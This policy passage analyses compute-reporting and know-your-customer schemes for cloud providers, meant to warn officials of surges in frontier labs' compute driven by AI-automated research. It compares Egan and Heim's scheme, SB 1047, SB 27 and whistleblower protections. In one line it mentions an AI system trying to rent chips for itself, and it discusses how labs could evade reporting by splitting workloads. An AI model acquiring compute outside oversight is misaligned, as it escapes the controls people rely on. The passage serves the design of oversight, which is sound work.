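A know-your-customer rule requires a company to verify its clients' identities and sometimes to report suspicious conduct. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed one for cloud providers, modelled on the rules for banks. It would cover any customer, American or foreign, whose total computing passed a threshold. They suggested setting the threshold initially at about the amount used to train GPT-4 and reviewing it regularly. Providers would convert the chip-hours they already bill into operations and set warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access.

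Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 operations. The hypothetical lab in the running example could run that many in about 46 hours on its original 300,000 chips, at 40% of their peak speed. Every frontier lab would therefore be far above the threshold all the time. A provider could use the threshold to decide which customers to watch, but not to detect a surge in their demand.

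The provider would collect the names of the customer's directors and ultimate owners, check them against official registries and ask what the compute was for. These checks could expose a shell company, or an AI system trying to rent chips for itself. They would add little for OpenAI or Anthropic, whose identities are already known. The continuing checks are more useful for early warning. A provider would look for orders larger than the customer's stated project needed, and for usage that didn't fit its stated purpose, such as training by a customer that had said it would only run finished models.

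Neither finding would automatically lead to a report, because the provider would report only customers that matched a "high-risk" profile written by the government. The reports would go to a new unit in the Commerce Department. Most of the suggested profile concerns sanctions, foreign ties and unexplained funding, but one item is a request for "significantly more compute power than is typically used" to develop leading models. A tripling of capacity might qualify, but the provider would have to decide what "significantly" meant, and it would compare the lab's request with industry norms instead of the lab's own past use.

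Egan and Heim wanted the president to create the scheme by executive order. Reports on a domestic lab's usage would probably need a new statute instead, because of the Stored Communications Act. Egan and Heim also expected the government to need extra authority to cover chip suppliers and companies that use their own compute.

Their scheme was designed for training, but labs now do much of their research by running models internally. *Beyond Training* (2026) warns that such rules fit inference poorly, because requests arrive in huge numbers and software generates many of them. This is less of a problem for a lab's internal agents, which run on capacity the lab has reserved as one large customer, so the provider can count the chips without following each request.

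### What the four roles would require

Heim and colleagues, who include Egan, want providers to do four jobs: secure AI systems, keep records, verify customers' claims and enforce rules.

Securing systems means guarding buildings, updating firmware and keeping customers' networks apart. Large providers already do this well enough to stop opportunistic attackers, but probably not a foreign government's hackers. Better security could prevent the theft of a model, but officials wouldn't learn anything about demand from it.

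Record keeping needs almost no new technology. Heim and colleagues recommend that providers track how fast a customer is computing as well as how much it has computed in total. A lab could stay below a reporting threshold at two clouds by starting to train a model at one and finishing at the other, but both providers could still tell from its speed that it was working on an unusually large scale.

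Verification is harder. A provider would collect examples of known workloads on each of its largest types of cluster and use them to train a classifier, a program that sorts workloads by their patterns of computing and network traffic. The customer would then declare what it planned to run, and the provider would investigate if the classifier's result didn't match. Researchers have built classifiers that distinguished ten kinds of AI model with 95% accuracy, using a dataset of more than 3,000 workloads. They ran most of the workloads themselves, under more uniform conditions than a commercial cloud would have. Heim and colleagues add that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each error could lead to a false report to a regulator.

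Enforcement is technically easy if providers cut off a customer's whole account. They can't currently stop one dangerous model and leave the customer's other work running unless they look at the code.

All this makes the provider powerful, and Heim and colleagues don't assume that it will be honest. They see "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" when a provider and a lab are the same company or close partners, because both profit from rapid progress. They suggest spot checks, a register of chip sales, and possibly licences that a dishonest provider could lose. An opioid distributor such as Masters could lose its registration without patients going short of medicine, but a government would hesitate to close Amazon's cloud, so spot checks against invoices are a more credible threat than revoking a licence.

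### California's attempts

The California Legislature included some of these ideas in *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill covered clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. An operator's duties would have begun when a customer used enough compute to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100 million.

The operator would have had to identify the customer, find out how it was paying and why it wanted the cluster, and assess whether it meant to train such a model. The operator would also have had to repeat these checks before each later use on that scale, log the internet addresses from which the customer managed its account, and be able to shut down the customer's resources promptly.

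The attorney general had to request the records, so someone would already have had to suspect a surge. Cloud providers could also have cited the Stored Communications Act as a reason to refuse, since the bill did not apply where it conflicted with federal law. The penalties were also small compared with the $3 billion that the hypothetical shareholder expected to lose by reporting a lab. An operator faced up to $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for later ones and $10 million in total for related violations.

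California has since concentrated on the labs. In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The recommendations that followed in November include independent verification during training and deployment, and a power to cap how much AI systems are used to design their successors (Newsroom America, 2026, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*).

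State Senator Josh Becker introduced a more specific bill, SB 27, on 7 December. It would make large frontier developers publish monthly, independently verified figures on how much of their compute goes to reducing risks, to research and to serving customers, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports the bill and expects it could seriously slow AI progress, because the state could also limit the share of compute a lab uses for research.

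SB 27 would require the lab to state what its chips were for, which is the largest gap in what suppliers know. It would also cover Google and Meta, which supply their own compute. But the lab would decide whether an ambiguous job counts as research, and it could leave out a cluster altogether. The verifier could use suppliers' invoices to check the lab's total, but not how the lab had divided it between research and other uses.

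### Adding up several suppliers

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a simple report that leaves little to a provider's judgement. Twice a year, each cloud provider would calculate how many operations every customer had used, compare the result with the chip-hours it had billed, and send the totals to the Commerce Department or accredited auditors. The proposal is meant to support export controls, but the same calculation would also work for measuring an American lab's use.

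Such a report would show a surge clearly but late. If the hypothetical lab tripled its capacity between 5 January and 2 March, its total for January to June would be more than two and a half times what its original chips could have done. Officials would first see that figure in July, four months after the surge ended.

The proposal also calls for providers to share information to catch customers that split their work among clouds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that providers' records also leave out compute that a lab owns. A neutral body could add up each customer's compute across suppliers, as the clearing house for opioid shipments does with those shipments, but suppliers would be safer if a statute expressly allowed them to report to it.

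Labs can now spread out even a single training run more easily. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet on machines that exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. Such infrequent traffic is hard for any one provider to recognise. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) models a training run split across groups of chips, each small enough to escape a proposed hardware-reporting rule. A rule based on a lab's total capacity would be harder to evade this way than one based on the size of a cluster or training run, because dividing the work doesn't reduce the number of chips, but it would have to count small sites as well as large ones.

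*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests hardware that automatically logs large-scale computing and sends the details to an overseer. This would cover labs that supply their own compute, and it would not depend on suppliers choosing to report. But labs already own or rent millions of chips that lack this feature, and Nvidia has opposed much milder tracking rules. A register of chip sales could start sooner, but it would show only who bought the chips, not which lab was renting them.

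Rules on reporting power use could also cover labs' own data centres. *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water* (Edwards, 2026) describes the Data Center Oversight Act, introduced in the House in late October 2026, which would make operators disclose who owns a site and how much energy it uses, with fines of up to $1 million a day. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) describes another bill, which would make AI data centres above 50 megawatts report their environmental footprint every year. Going by the figures Anthropic announced for Colossus 1, 50 megawatts is enough for about 37,000 chips. Neither bill is meant to warn of accelerating research, and an annual energy figure wouldn't show that a data centre already running at capacity had switched from serving customers to running experiments.

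### Protecting employees who speak up

Most of these designs depend on suppliers cooperating with the authorities, as *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes. If a supplier hides a surge in a client's demand, one of its employees may be the only person able to expose it. Egan and Heim suggest rewarding employees who report violations, and Heim and colleagues think this could help where a supplier and a lab have close ties.

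SB 1047 would have given whistleblowers unusually broad protection. It would have barred developers and their contractors from punishing an employee who told the state that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the employer had broken no law. It isn't clear whether a cloud provider would have counted as a contractor. California's SB 53 bans retaliation against employees who report safety risks and requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel, according to the National Law Review. Those protections cover only the labs' own staff, so they wouldn't protect an Amazon account manager who reported a surge in Anthropic's demand.

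A reward would do little by itself, because governments usually pay for tips about violations, and a lab can legally triple its compute. If the law required suppliers to report, an account manager at Amazon could report the company for failing to file, which is much easier to prove than a dangerous acceleration in research. The law would also have to let employees hand over customer records and protect them from breach of contract and trade secret claims.

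### How the designs compare

The table leaves out the Cloud Security Act, which would only permit reports and only on customers linked to foreign adversaries.

| Design | American labs? | Labs that supply themselves? | Safe harbour? | Several suppliers combined? | Judgement or fixed number? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim's scheme | Yes | Possibly, with extra authority | Possible antitrust protection for sharing | Yes, through sharing between providers | A number decides whom to check, but many reports need judgement |
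| Heim and colleagues' four roles | Yes | Yes | Not specified | Yes, through sharing between providers | Both |
| SB 1047's cluster duties | Yes | Only through separate duties on developers | No | No | A number, then judgement about the customer's intent |
| Twice-yearly compute totals | Not the aim, but possible | No | Not specified | Yes, if providers share information | Fixed calculation |
| Chip-based reporting | Yes | Yes | Less necessary | Yes | Fixed number |
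| Data-centre energy bills | Yes | Yes | Not specified | Only if someone adds up the sites | Measured energy use |
| SB 27's monthly reports | Yes | Yes | Not applicable; the lab reports | Yes, in the lab's own total | Figures, but the lab classifies its work |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, if extended to suppliers | Yes | For the employee | No | Employee's judgement |

Reporting rules for suppliers work better when they ask for fixed numbers than when they ask for judgement. A requirement to report numbers is easier to defend under the First Amendment, and a supplier that owns shares in a lab can't understate them without lying. A provider's judgement might catch a danger that the numbers miss, but the provider often has little information to base it on. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) doubts that heavy use of inference would look exceptional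 to a cloud provider.

### Objections to a reporting duty

The same paper cites the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that considers know-your-customer rules for cloud providers incompatible with privacy rules. This is a serious objection to a rule that covers every foreign customer, as Commerce's January 2024 proposal would have. A rule for a handful of labs would involve little personal information. Officials counting a listed company's chips would also not need its shareholders' home addresses.

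Foreign customers might still trust American clouds less, and they have some reason to. Heim and colleagues note that the US government used its foreign intelligence powers to access at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts in 2022, and that the European Court of Justice has twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States. They suggest that a provider could report a customer from an allied country to that country's government instead of to the US government. A duty that covered only American labs would avoid most of this problem, although foreign companies might reasonably wonder whether Congress would later extend it.

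Labs could also move to their own data centres or to other countries to avoid being reported. Using their own sites wouldn't help if chip suppliers and the labs themselves had to report too. Moving abroad takes time, and Anthropic's minimum commitments to its three main clouds would be expensive to abandon. But a lab can put its next data centre wherever it likes, and some governments might offer light regulation to attract it, much as Ireland attracted companies with low taxes. Heim and colleagues propose that the United States and its allies sell advanced chips only to countries that adopt similar oversight. That could work while the United States and its allies control the supply of the best chips, though it would also give other countries a strong reason to develop their own.

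The risk of leaks to competitors is harder to dismiss, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all compete with the labs they supply. Egan and Heim point out that US antitrust agencies have accepted carefully designed arrangements for sharing information about cyberattacks. That precedent only partly applies, because the number of chips a rival has ordered for next spring reveals its business plans, unlike a description of a computer virus. Suppliers should therefore send their figures to the agency and receive no information in return. The agency could still leak the combined figures, which would be valuable to anyone trading a listed lab's shares, so officials would need the same trading restrictions as people who handle unpublished company accounts.

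A government might also use the reports as leverage over a lab. It could threaten to restrict the lab's compute during an unrelated dispute, or learn of a breakthrough and demand early access for the military. Confidentiality makes this worse because the public wouldn't know what officials had seen. Heim and colleagues want to keep verification separate from enforcement, which would help if one agency received the figures and another had to justify any restriction. SB 27 would require regulatory findings and a review of less burdensome options before the state set a limit. Courts and congressional committees could also review how officials used the reports. These safeguards wouldn't fully protect a lab from a president determined to punish it, but such a president can already use subpoenas, contracts and export licences.

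### The hypothetical lab under a combined design

Congress could combine the best features of these proposals in one law. Every company that sells, leases or rents AI chips to a frontier lab would have to tell one agency, by the tenth of each month, how many chips the lab had at the end of the previous month. The company would also list orders due over the next four months and any fees for early delivery. A lab that used its parent's chips would report those itself. The law would include an exception to the Stored Communications Act, a safe harbour and regular checks against invoices. Separately, each lab would report how it divided its compute, as SB 27 proposes.

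Suppose the hypothetical lab adds its 600,000 chips at a steady pace from 5 January to 2 March. On 10 February, with almost three weeks of the surge left, the agency would learn that the lab's capacity had risen from 300,000 to about 579,000 chips by the end of January. If the lab had signed all its orders by the end of December, the list of coming deliveries would show the full 900,000 on 10 January, five days after the first new chips arrived.

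Under an alternative rule, each supplier would report only when its own business with the lab more than doubled within 90 days. The neocloud would pass that threshold around 9 February. The other three suppliers would not report, because the first hyperscaler's business would grow by 80%, the second's would exactly double, and the chip supplier would have no earlier sales to compare. The agency would learn of an expansion of 80,000 chips and miss the other 520,000.

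The combined figures would also help distinguish this surge from ordinary growth. Anthropic's compute spending rose by roughly 70% or more in both the second and third quarters of 2026, so a threshold of 50% a quarter would have flagged it twice. The hypothetical lab grows by 93% in less than four weeks. That wouldn't prove that AI is accelerating the lab's research, but it would justify calling the lab the same day.

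The lab's own report would add the missing information about what the compute was used for. If the lab reassigned its chips steadily, research's share of its compute would have risen from 50% at the start of January to about 78% by the end of the month. Officials could check the lab's total against the suppliers' figures and ask the verifier how the lab had classified its internal agents.

They would then need a plan, and the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposes deciding in advance which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks. If a lab crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move compute towards serving customers or making further automation safer. Without such a plan, the agency could spend the remaining three weeks deciding whether it had any power to act.

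If the lab had simply switched the 150,000 chips from serving customers to doing research, every supplier would have reported the same number as the month before. Officials would have had to rely on the lab's own report and on a verifier able to check whether it was true.
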